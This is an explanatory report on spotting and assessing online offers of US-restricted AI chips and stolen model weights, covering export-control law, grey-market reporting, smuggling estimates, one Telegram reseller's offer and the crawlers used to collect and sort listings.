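# Detecting illicit sales of restricted AI chips and stolen model weights on online marketplaces

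## What may not be sold, and where it is offered

Traders use shopping sites, social networks and messaging channels to offer advanced chips that US law forbids them to supply to certain countries or buyers without a licence. Far more rarely, someone copies the file containing a company's private AI model and posts it or tries to sell it. Export-control agencies, chip makers, AI laboratories, journalists and the sites' moderators all have reasons to look for such offers, check what the seller really has, and take the offer down or investigate the seller. They have learned much more about chip sales than about stolen models.

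### Chips, servers and weights

An AI chip is a processor designed to train or run large AI models. Both tasks require enormous numbers of multiplications, and these chips perform many thousands of them at once. The best known come from the American company Nvidia. Its H100 and H200, from the Hopper generation, and its B300, from the later Blackwell generation, appear repeatedly below. Data centres rarely install single chips, so the usual unit of sale is a server with eight, wired together to share the work on one model. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

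Model weights are the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the file of those numbers and the code to run it has a working model. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. The largest models take up terabytes, which still fit on a few ordinary disks.

Governments restrict the chips because large numbers of them can train AI models that could be used to cause harm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, the laws that require a licence to send certain goods or technology to certain destinations or users. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the newest US rule on the subject, lists the feared harms as better weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage, theft of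 algorithms and disinformation.

Laboratories guard model weights for a different reason. Anyone who gets a copy has the product without having paid for the training, and can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. The owner also cannot get the weights back. Unlike a smuggled server, which is in one place and leaves the seller's hands when sold, a weights file stays with the thief, who can sell it again.

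### When a chip sale breaks US law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised rule grades a chip by total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The strictest category of chip starts at a TPP of 4,800.

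Whether a sale is legal depends on the chip model, where the chip is going, who is buying it, and whether BIS has licensed the deal. Here, a restricted chip is one that nobody may export or resell to certain places or buyers without a BIS licence. Selling the same chip to a hospital in Ohio may be legal.

US jurisdiction continues after the first sale. It covers export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfer", a change of user or use inside a single foreign country. It also covers chips that have never been in the United States. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule brings foreign-made goods under US law if they depend on US technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips.

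Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the buyer's nationality as well as its address. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates a requirement dating from November 2023: a seller needs a licence to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is in Jakarta. The same applies if the headquarters or parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"). In November 2026 BIS went further and asserted that the requirement had always covered deals on such a company's behalf, including any in which it was the direct or indirect purchaser. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as an expansive "clarification", and Morrison Foerster regards BIS's claims about past data-centre arrangements as contestable.

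That assertion appeared in the preamble to the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Following an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "AI", but the chips are the same. The important change for anyone reading advertisements is a new licence requirement for advanced chips sent to or moved within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose these five countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, which means redirecting lawfully sold goods to a forbidden buyer or country. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

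Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that such shipments and transfers need licences for the first time. Before that date, a Malaysian dealer could resell a B300 server to another Malaysian firm without a US licence, so long as no Chinese or other restricted party was behind the purchase. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Goods already in transit had 30 days to arrive. BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case and weigh how well each country polices its own exports, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*.

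The rule's other main part covers rented computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, by the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The test continues to apply after delivery. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under a new authorisation requirement if the operator changes what it does with their capacity.

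The older and newer controls together set roughly the following rules for each destination, based on Holland & Knight and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A "presumption of denial" means that BIS refuses a license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

| Destination | US position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| China (including Hong Kong) and Macau | Licence needed. Case-by-case review for chips of the H200's class, presumption of denial for faster ones |
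| Russia, Iran, North Korea and other D:5 countries | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence needed, also for transfers inside the country. Case-by-case review. Exclusion for recipients with a US headquarters or parent |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence needed except between preapproved entities, presumption of approval |
| Most countries on BIS's lists for national-security or missile concerns (groups D:1 and D:4) | Licence needed, presumption of approval |
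| Elsewhere | No licence by destination, but one if the buyer or its parent is based in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or if a data centre will exceed the 12 million TPP limit |

BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so details may still change, but compliance does not wait for them.

An advertisement from October 2026 shows how much a reader must know to judge one offer. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026) reports research by WireScreen, a firm that studies Chinese companies, on a reseller named Foshan Runli Technology. On its Russian-language Telegram channel, Runli offered 80 eight-chip B300 servers, said to be in Malaysia, for shipment to Hong Kong and then to Russia or elsewhere. The Hong Kong leg needs a US licence because the US has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes since December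 2020. The Russian leg also needs one, and US policy since February 2022 has been to deny such applications. TechRadar places the offer in a grey zone until the servers leave Malaysia, which would have been right before 19 November for a dealer with no Chinese connection. But Runli is registered in Foshan, China. If it had already bought the servers, the sale to Runli probably needed a licence too, under the 2023 requirement. If it was only brokering somebody else's stock, a licence may not have been needed at that stage. WireScreen could not confirm that any Runli shipment had contained a restricted Nvidia chip.

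A listing is any public or semi-public offer to sell. It typically gives the chip model, a price, and perhaps a quantity and a city, but rarely the shipping route. It cannot identify the buyer, because no buyer has come forward yet. Nothing on the chip would show a licence either, because BIS authorises transactions between particular parties and does not certify chips.

### China and the transit countries

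A trader in Shenzhen who resells a B300 may be breaking US law but not Chinese law. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of a Washington Post report from the city's Huaqiangbei electronics market, states that Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of these chips. This is one line of newspaper reporting rather than a legal opinion, but the sellers' behaviour is consistent with it. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, drawing on the same report, describes sellers openly quoting $3 million or more for an eight-chip server, five to six times the American price. Such resale outside the maker's authorised channels is usually called "grey market", whether or not it is illegal where it happens.

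The US government permits some sales of advanced chips to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. From 15 January 2026, BIS reviewed such exports case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions included third-party testing in the United States, customer checks, and a cap on shipments to China and Macau of half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports ten approved buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

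Beijing then kept most of the chips out because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. It admitted the H200 only under its own case-by-case import licences. Each approved company's US allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong when Nvidia disclosed on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the company gave no reason. In May 2026 Beijing also barred the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia had cut down to satisfy US export rules.

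Because of these decisions, a moderator who sees an H200 on a Chinese site can infer almost nothing about smuggling from the model name. The chip may have come in under licences from both governments, been part of the stock in Hong Kong, or been diverted from Malaysia, and it would look the same in a photograph. US law still applies to a licensed chip, since a resale by the approved company to another Chinese user would ordinarily count as an in-country transfer. A B300 is less ambiguous, because the US has never allowed direct sales of Blackwell chips to China.

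BIS can threaten a dealer in a transit country such as Malaysia with penalties or the loss of future supply, but it needs the host government's cooperation to search a warehouse there. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required its own permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Enforcement has been slower. TechRadar quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, on 18 November 2026 as saying that investigations into alleged re-exports were under way but that he had seen no documentary proof. The November rule puts more pressure on host governments, since Commerce may respond to tolerance of evasion with import restrictions or tighter licensing for the whole country.

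### What makes weights stolen

No comparable licensing system exists for model weights, though the United States had one on paper for less than two years. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which included a control on model weights, classified as 4E091. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the control covered closed-weight models (those whose weights the developer does not publish) trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, about what 8,000 H100s perform in a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, with a presumption of denial outside a group of US allies. A companion provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad on controlled US chips.

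BIS never enforced the classification or its companion provision. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, and the rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed both. A seller of stolen weights therefore breaks no export control written for weights, though general embargoes and restrictions on dealing with listed parties might still cover a transfer to, for example, Iran or a blacklisted institute. The November rule affects models in only one case. A data centre may need a licence for its chips if a customer uses them to train or supply models for a Chinese company, but even then BIS controls only the chips, not the weights.

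The remaining protection is the law that covers any company's confidential files, under which "stolen" can mean several things. The plain sense, theft of property, fits worst, because statutes on stolen goods were written for physical things and a laboratory still has its weights after somebody copies them. In 2012 a US appeals court overturned programmer Sergey Aleynikov's conviction under the federal stolen-property act for copying trading software from Goldman Sachs, because the code was not "goods" and he had not deprived the bank of its use. Laws against computer intrusion punish a hacker for breaking in, but they are harder to apply to a stranger who later offers the file, or to an employee who had permission to open it.

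Trade-secret law fits much better. It protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a guarded server easily meet both conditions. US law also makes it a crime to receive, buy or possess a trade secret knowing that it was stolen, provided the holder means to profit and to injure the owner, so a reseller can be liable as well as the thief. The protection weakens once the weights are widely available. Someone who downloads them after they have been on public sites for months may not be liable to the laboratory, because they are no longer secret.

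Websites are best prepared to handle copyright claims, since they already have procedures for removing pirated films and software. But copyright protects human authorship, and an optimisation program computes a model's weights. United States law has not settled whether weights qualify as a protected work, so a laboratory that demands their removal on this ground cannot be sure its claim is valid. The code that accompanies the weights usually qualifies for copyright protection.

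Re-uploading a published model under another name is a fourth situation that can look like theft but is not. Many developers publish their weights under a licence that forbids certain uses or requires credit. Someone who re-uploads such a model under another name may breach that licence, and possibly infringe copyright, but has not stolen a secret. Here, "stolen weights" means weights that someone copied or passed on without the owner's permission while the owner was keeping them private.

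### Where the offers appear

Chip sellers use the ordinary commercial internet. Consumer shopping sites such as eBay, or Xianyu in China, suit single cards and used servers. Business-to-business storefronts suit dealers, who show a catalogue and give quotations on request, so the price and often the exact contents of an order never appear in public. Runli had an Alibaba storefront of this kind for about four years, where it looked like a general dealer in servers from Supermicro, Dell, xFusion and Lenovo. WireScreen found the company's dozens of advertisements for restricted chips on its Telegram channel.

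Messaging channels like that one work as broadcast lists that anyone may be able to join but search engines may not index. Smaller sellers similarly post pictures on social networks and ask readers to continue in a private chat. Some sales involve no listing. The Huaqiangbei sellers found their servers by telephoning suppliers, and according to The Insider they keep stock in warehouses in Shenzhen and Hong Kong and show it only after the customer has paid. Buyers also write directly to dealers. TechRadar mentions a Chinese factory that asked for H100s and H200s on behalf of Russian customers from an American computer company, which bluntly refused.

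Specialist marketplaces for AI hardware handle larger lots, and the offers on them are often legal. The president of GPU Mart, one such marketplace, told CNBC that companies had put unusually many Nvidia chips up for sale since BIS announced its new rule, with deals under discussion for thousands of B300s. According to Hindustan Times's summary of the report, the chips seem to have been meant for data centres that would have rented them to Chinese companies. The chips' owners are apparently looking for other buyers because of the rule. A jump in listings after November 2026 may therefore reflect compliance as much as smuggling.

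Stolen weights are offered in different places from chips, because a site can deliver weights as well as advertise them. A model hub is a website that hosts weights for download, and Hugging Face is the largest. The hub's operator stores the suspect file and can examine it, whereas a shopping site never handles the chips sold through it. Cloud-storage and file-hosting services also store the file, but they usually know less about what it is. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system in which a short link leads the downloader to pieces of the file on other users' computers, so there is no central copy to remove. Criminal forums are the most like an ordinary market. A seller there posts a description and perhaps a sample, then delivers the file privately after payment, so an investigator who sees the post has only the seller's word that the weights exist.

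## What listings for restricted chips show

Journalists and researchers have searched Chinese websites for restricted chips several times since 2023 and found many offers each time. Some counted sellers and others counted advertisements, so their figures are hard to compare, and none could count the chips themselves.

### What reporters found in 2023 and 2024

A June 2023 Reuters investigation, reprinted by Inquirer Business as *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023), found about 40 sellers of the A100, the H100's predecessor, on one electronics procurement website. Most were in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei market. Sellers also listed the A100 on the shopping site Taobao, on Xiaohongshu, which resembles Instagram, and on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Shops in Huaqiangbei did not display the chips, but customers who asked discreetly could get a quote. Reuters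 and the later newspaper report from the same market both stated that buying and selling these chips was not illegal in China.

The reporters also spoke to ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China. All ten said they could easily get small numbers of A100s, and two in Huaqiangbei wanted $20,000 per chip, double the usual price. Only one could supply the newer H100. Some warned that refurbished chips were commonly passed off as A100s. A department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong had received real ones, buying four A100s from local vendors for research. Reuters could not estimate how many chips were entering China in total.

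Two American newspapers counted more sellers in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, collects their figures. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that more than 70 distributors were active on online marketplaces and that its reporters had been in direct contact with 25. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. The two lists probably overlap, so adding them together would likely count some sellers twice.

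The sellers varied widely in size. Many of those in the Journal's report handled dozens of chips a month. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. According to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over 100 million shipped to China*, another trader showed the Times evidence of a single shipment of more than 2,000 chips, worth $103 million, from Hong Kong to the mainland in April 2024. A count of stores therefore doesn't measure how many chips they sell.

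### A search of three Chinese platforms

Grunewald and Fist (2025) counted online listings for export-controlled chips in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes the market as of December 2024. They searched Baidu Tieba, a discussion forum often used as an informal marketplace; JD.com, a large shopping site known for electronics; and Taobao, the biggest shopping site in China. Software retrieved possible listings, and the researchers checked each one by hand to see whether the seller claimed to offer export-controlled chips. They found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards, and describe the search as non-exhaustive.

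They looked only for the H100 and H200. Nvidia released both after the first US controls took effect, so Chinese companies could not have lawfully stockpiled them beforehand, as they might have done with the A100s in the 2023 reports. This made the results less ambiguous, but the search found fewer listings because it left out the A100, as well as the A800 and H800, two slower versions that Nvidia made for China until BIS banned them too. Anyone repeating the search today would need to be more careful with the H200, because some have since entered China under licence.

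The manual check could remove irrelevant results, such as an accessory for an H100 server, but it could not show that a seller was telling the truth. Many listings included photographs, but these do not prove that the seller has the goods, because they may be old or copied from another advertisement.

Some of the posts on Baidu Tieba also mentioned how much stock the seller had. Converted into single chips, the figures averaged around 1,200 for sellers of servers and 400 for sellers of cards. If every seller on all three platforms held the average amount, the total would be:

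57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 68,400 + 30,000 = 98,400 chips

Grunewald and Fist round this to about 100,000 and call the underlying data patchy and probably unreliable. The averages come from sellers on one forum who stated a quantity, and sellers with larger quantities may well have been more likely to do so. The calculation then applies these averages to shops on JD.com and Taobao that gave no quantity.

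The implied value of the stock is another reason to doubt the calculation. Grunewald and Fist describe an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the average server advertiser would have had $60 million of stock, and the 132 listings together would represent nearly $5 billion. A few large dealers might hold $60 million of stock, but it seems more likely that many of the advertisers were brokers who only had contact with a supplier, and that several were offering the same servers. The calculation would count those servers once for each broker, so 1,200 chips advertised by ten brokers would be counted as 12,000.

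Grunewald and Fist expect that at least some of the listings were fraudulent or for counterfeit goods, which would also inflate the total. But the total leaves out unlisted sales, which probably include the largest deals, because a company that wants thousands of chips can get a better price and more reliable delivery by negotiating with a supplier further up the chain. The order for 2,400 H100s went through a broker in Malaysia, who set up a shell company there for the Chinese buyer, with its own website and email address. He also rented space in a data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out, and the total of 98,400 could be several times too high or too low.

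The wording of the advertisements may be more informative than their number. Some Chinese retailers offered banned Nvidia chips inside servers built by Chinese manufacturers, including Inspur. Grunewald and Fist infer that smugglers were bringing in loose cards or chip modules as well as finished servers, and that someone in China was assembling the loose parts into servers. An investigator who looked only for shipments of complete American servers would miss the trade in loose parts.

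### From counting sellers to estimating the whole trade

Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity thousands of times and records the spread of the results. Their estimate covers a year of smuggling, while the 98,400 figure is a stock on one date, so the first does not confirm the second.

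The simulation covers two smuggling routes. In the first, many small vendors buy chips through shell companies abroad. Grunewald and Fist assumed 38 to 150 vendors, about half to double the number in the Journal's report, which roughly matched what they found in their own search. They assumed each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, cloud companies in South and South-East Asia order chips for a real data centre and send some of them on to China. Public reporting in 2024 was overwhelmingly about the small vendors, so the simulation assigns a 75 per cent chance that only the first route mattered, 20 per cent that both did, and 5 per cent that the whole picture was wrong.

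Part of the justification for the vendor count is a claim that the Journal's reporters had verified 25 of the 70 distributors. In the article, as Epoch quotes it, the reporters claim only to have had direct contact with those 25. A seller who answers messages is more likely to be genuine than one who doesn't, but may still have no chips.

In April 2026, Epoch AI extended this work to the end of 2025. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by then, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's. Epoch counts only chips that physically entered the country, so it leaves out those in foreign data centres that rent capacity to Chinese companies.

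Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch therefore estimated the total smuggled in two ways, from evidence about chips going missing and from evidence about the Chinese resale market.

The diversion model starts with cases from indictments and investigative journalism, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases that are still largely allegations, one about Supermicro servers and the other about the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of that computing power. Epoch lowers the total because some reports may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the total to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling.

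The assumed detection rate matters most. Epoch took it from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect about 25 to 33 per cent of offences. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a chip dealer can read years of invoices, while a drug seizure reveals only one parcel. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on chips. Epoch's main text allows for a detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note in the same report gives 10 to 60. Lowering the rate from 80 to 10 per cent multiplies the estimate by eight.

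Only the resale model uses listings. It multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each sells in a year, then scales up the result to include chips that companies import without a vendor. For 2024, Epoch kept its earlier ranges for the number of vendors, 38 to 150, and for sales, which comes to between 204 and 12,000 chips per vendor per year. It assumed that vendors and brokers handled about 82 per cent of the trade.

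A rough version of the calculation fits on one line. When a range covers such different magnitudes, the sensible midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the low end times the high end. That gives about 75.5 vendors, each selling about 1,565 chips:

75.5 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 144,000 chips in 2024

This calculation simplifies Epoch's method and probably gives too low a figure, because a few very large vendors pull the average well above the median. If sales follow a lognormal curve, the usual choice for such a range, the median vendor sells 1,565 chips but the average is about 2,700, and 75 vendors who varied independently would together sell closer to 250,000. Epoch's vendors vary individually but also share good and bad years, so its method falls somewhere between the two calculations. After including the diversion evidence, Epoch published a figure of 169,000 chips for 2024.

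Finding every chip seller on the Chinese internet would barely narrow the estimate, because a listing rarely reveals how many chips the seller sells in a year. The high end of the range for sales per vendor is nearly sixty times the low end, compared with about four times for the number of vendors.

Epoch had even less evidence for 2025. Fewer journalists counted vendors that year, so it widened its range to between 20 and 200 vendors. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times had identified one dealer, Gate of the Era, with almost $400 million of sales in that period.

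| Epoch's estimate through 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion model | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale model | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch combined the models by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging them raises the median. The agreement between the models is encouraging, but they are not fully independent. Five of the cases on Epoch's list are evidence in both, and nobody knows how many of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China came from the Supermicro scheme. Averaging also narrows the interval, and may narrow it more than the overlapping evidence justifies.

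Nvidia disputes the importance of this smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes the company as saying that diversion in recent court cases amounted to "less than one half of one percent". That is much lower than Epoch's estimate of 3 per cent of world computing power, partly because court cases include only smuggling that prosecutors have discovered and charged. Epoch's list of alleged cases would come to a little over 1 per cent even without any allowance for undiscovered ones. An amount that is small relative to worldwide sales can also be a large share of what China has.

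### Advertisements without stock

By 2025 sellers were advertising Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, a Tom's Hardware article about a Financial Times investigation from July of that year, describes open advertisements on Douyin and Xiaohongshu for everything from gaming cards to complete servers with the B200. The Financial Times put sales of restricted chips in China at more than $1 billion in three months. It based that figure on sales contracts, company filings and people who had taken part in the deals, rather than the advertisements' claims.

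Some of the same distributors were already advertising the B300, which Nvidia had not yet begun to sell, and promised to have it in stock once it came out. Those posts were not evidence of B300s in China, because no customer anywhere could have bought one yet. Smugglers had brought B300s into China by 2026, when a B300 server cost about $1 million there, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The distributors may therefore have kept their promise.

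Even a serial number is weak evidence that a seller has the chips. According to Calcalist's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, merchants said that sellers were evading tighter inspections in Singapore and Taiwan by stamping the identification numbers of restricted systems onto older machines. A photograph of such a label would also mislead someone reading a listing. Nvidia told the newspaper that "anonymous dealers claiming to have Blackwell systems" could not provide the support that customers want, though the company has a commercial reason to discourage grey-market buyers.

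### Eighty servers on Telegram

The best-documented recent example of a public offer is the reseller Foshan Runli Technology's offer of 80 B300 servers, which raised the legal questions discussed earlier. In the original report, *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (WireScreen, 24 November 2026), Bethany Allen identified several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one of the companies says it gets the chips from Malaysia.

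Runli opened its Russian-language Telegram channel in July 2023. According to TechRadar, WireScreen counted dozens of advertisements for restricted chips there, dating from November 2025 onwards. On 15 September 2026 the company offered one B300 server, in stock in Malaysia and deliverable to Russia. On 12 October it offered both the 80 servers and two Lenovo servers with eight H200s each. In July it had advertised rugged laptops with powerful gaming chips for "military and special projects".

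The 80 servers would contain 640 chips. TechRadar values them at roughly $80 million, using the Chinese grey-market price from April 2026, though sellers in Shenzhen have since asked about three times as much. That is a remarkably large quantity for a general dealer to offer on a messaging channel. The advertisement doesn't show whether Runli had the servers, had an option to buy them, or only hoped to find a supplier once a customer came forward.

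WireScreen tried to find out whether Runli had delivered anything. Trade records from the data company 52WMB show three years of Runli shipments to Russian firms, some of them from Hong Kong. The goods included servers and semiconductors. One customer was PSK Patriot, a St Petersburg electronics firm that says it supplies equipment for Russian state defence orders. The European Union sanctioned the firm in October 2026. The records do not list the maker of the processors, so they do not show whether any of the chips were restricted. WireScreen could not establish how the customers used the equipment.

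The trade records make the offer more credible because they show that Runli is a working exporter with Russian customers. That rules out the simplest fraud, in which someone copies a photograph, takes a deposit and disappears. But the records do not link Runli to any of the 80 servers. To establish that link, an investigator would need serial numbers, a warehouse inspection, or a test purchase, which means posing as a customer to learn what the seller supplies.

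Runli posted again on 19 November, the day the new US rule took effect. It warned readers not to count any longer on lawful re-export of goods held in Malaysia or Hong Kong, and acknowledged that its route to Russia did not by itself avoid US export controls. The post would make it hard for the company to deny knowing about the rules.

### The sell-off of November 2026

Nobody has measured the sell-off of B300s that followed the new rule. In a CNBC report summarised by Hindustan Times, GPU Mart's president and two anonymous sources all linked the increase in chips for sale to the rule. GPU Mart knew of one seller that had directly linked its own sales to the rule. None of the three sources gave the number of listings before or after the rule, so the increase is only their impression.

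Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* cites an index from the company Liquid Compute, on which the price of renting one B300 fell roughly 7 per cent in about a month, from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19. Liquid Compute's chief executive said that data centres in Asia had lost their Chinese customers and were looking for American ones. Spare capacity at these data centres would be expected to lower prices, although a month is a short period and other causes could move the price that much.

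A monitoring program that searched for "B300" and "Malaysia" would have flagged any such offers from Malaysian data centres along with Runli's. A graph of the results could have shown smuggling rising sharply just as one cause of smuggling was going away. Anyone who tracks listings over time therefore needs to know who is selling and to whom.

### How much an offer can prove

A saved copy of a listing is good evidence that a particular account offered a particular product on a certain date, and of the price if one was stated. It may also contain a telephone number, company name, warehouse location or photograph that connects the seller to other advertisements. Many independent listings, followed up by reporters who speak to the sellers and see contracts, are good evidence that a market exists. Grunewald and Fist recommend treating their 132 listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

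Public records can provide more evidence about individual sales than advertisements can, but they cover far fewer sales. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in a document. At TechRadar's valuation, Runli's single advertisement offered chips worth six times as much as all 50 shipments, but it is weaker evidence that chips moved because it shows only that somebody wanted to sell.

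Installed chips provide a third kind of evidence. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported 32 B300s at internet addresses in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, Lava found them through a server-monitoring tool that operators had left open to the public. The tool showed each chip's exact model and unique identifier, so the evidence did not depend on a seller's claims. However, an operator can route traffic through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and Lava said the data did not establish any export violation.

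A listing reveals a chip's identifier only if the seller chooses to show it, and it cannot show that a sale took place. It can sometimes help establish what the seller knew, which monitoring data and customs records leave open. US law imposes criminal penalties only for wilful violations, but Grunewald and Fist note that the penalties also cover attempting a violation, conspiring to commit one or helping someone else commit one. Most sellers give a prosecutor little to use because they name a chip and a price but not the destination. Runli, by contrast, named the chips, the country where it said they were, the city they would pass through and the destination country.

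## How suspicious listings are found and ranked

One person can read a few hundred listings by hand, as in the 2024 search of three Chinese platforms. Monitoring many sites every week requires software that collects listings in bulk, discards nearly all of them and ranks the rest for human review. Most published systems detect listings for drugs, weapons, stolen passwords and animal products, so their scores are only a rough guide to how well the same methods would detect listings for AI servers.

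### Gathering the listings

The choice of sites limits what a monitor can find. A monitor that watched only Alibaba, for example, would have missed Foshan Runli's Telegram advertisements.

Choosing search terms involves a trade-off between missing offers and collecting irrelevant results. Barbosa, Gondhali and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces*, note that searching eBay for "shark" returns toys, shirts and Shark-brand vacuum cleaners along with shark parts. "Shark jaw" works better but still returns fossil teeth, which are irrelevant to a study of shark killing. They prefer broad terms because relevant ads missed by a narrow search cannot be recovered later, and they accept that as few as 5 per cent of the results may concern animals. A search for "H100" would similarly return cooling parts, computing time for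 rent and job advertisements. The list of terms would also need server model names, part numbers and the words that sellers use in Chinese and Russian.

A program called a crawler then downloads the results by opening web pages and following their links. Barbosa and colleagues' crawler collected 699,907 usable ads from 33 shopping sites in a month. Another program extracted the price, seller's name, product type, description and image from each page, so that ads from different sites could go into one table. For chips, the table would also need the quantity, the stated location of the goods, the delivery destinations and the warranty. Sellers often put these details in free text or in a photograph.

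In the study closest to chip listings, *Searching for Illicit Dual Use Items in Online Marketplaces*, Lee, Arno and Salisbury (2017) looked for dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also help someone build weapons of mass destruction. They found that anyone with basic programming skills and open-source software could harvest marketplace pages on a large scale, but that the resulting data were "of generally poor quality". They expected machine learning to help, and it has since made extraction much easier, but it can't extract a destination if the seller didn't include one.

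### Sorting the offers

The simplest way to sort listings is to compare them with a list of forbidden products. The European Commission's *The Safety Gate Rapid Alert System in 2024* (2025) describes a crawler that searches web shops for products that national authorities have already reported as dangerous, so that officials can have the offers removed. According to Eunews, the crawler processed about 4,000 reports in 2024, analysed nearly 1.6 million websites and flagged about 5,300. This approach works for dangerous toys because shops may not sell them to anyone in the European Union. A crawler using a list of restricted chip models would find B300s just as easily, but many of those offers could be legal.

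When no list of exact products exists, a program has to learn from examples. Someone labels several hundred or several thousand ads as relevant or irrelevant, and the program, called a classifier, learns to predict the labels of new ads. Labelling takes a lot of work, and since relevant ads are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to learn from.

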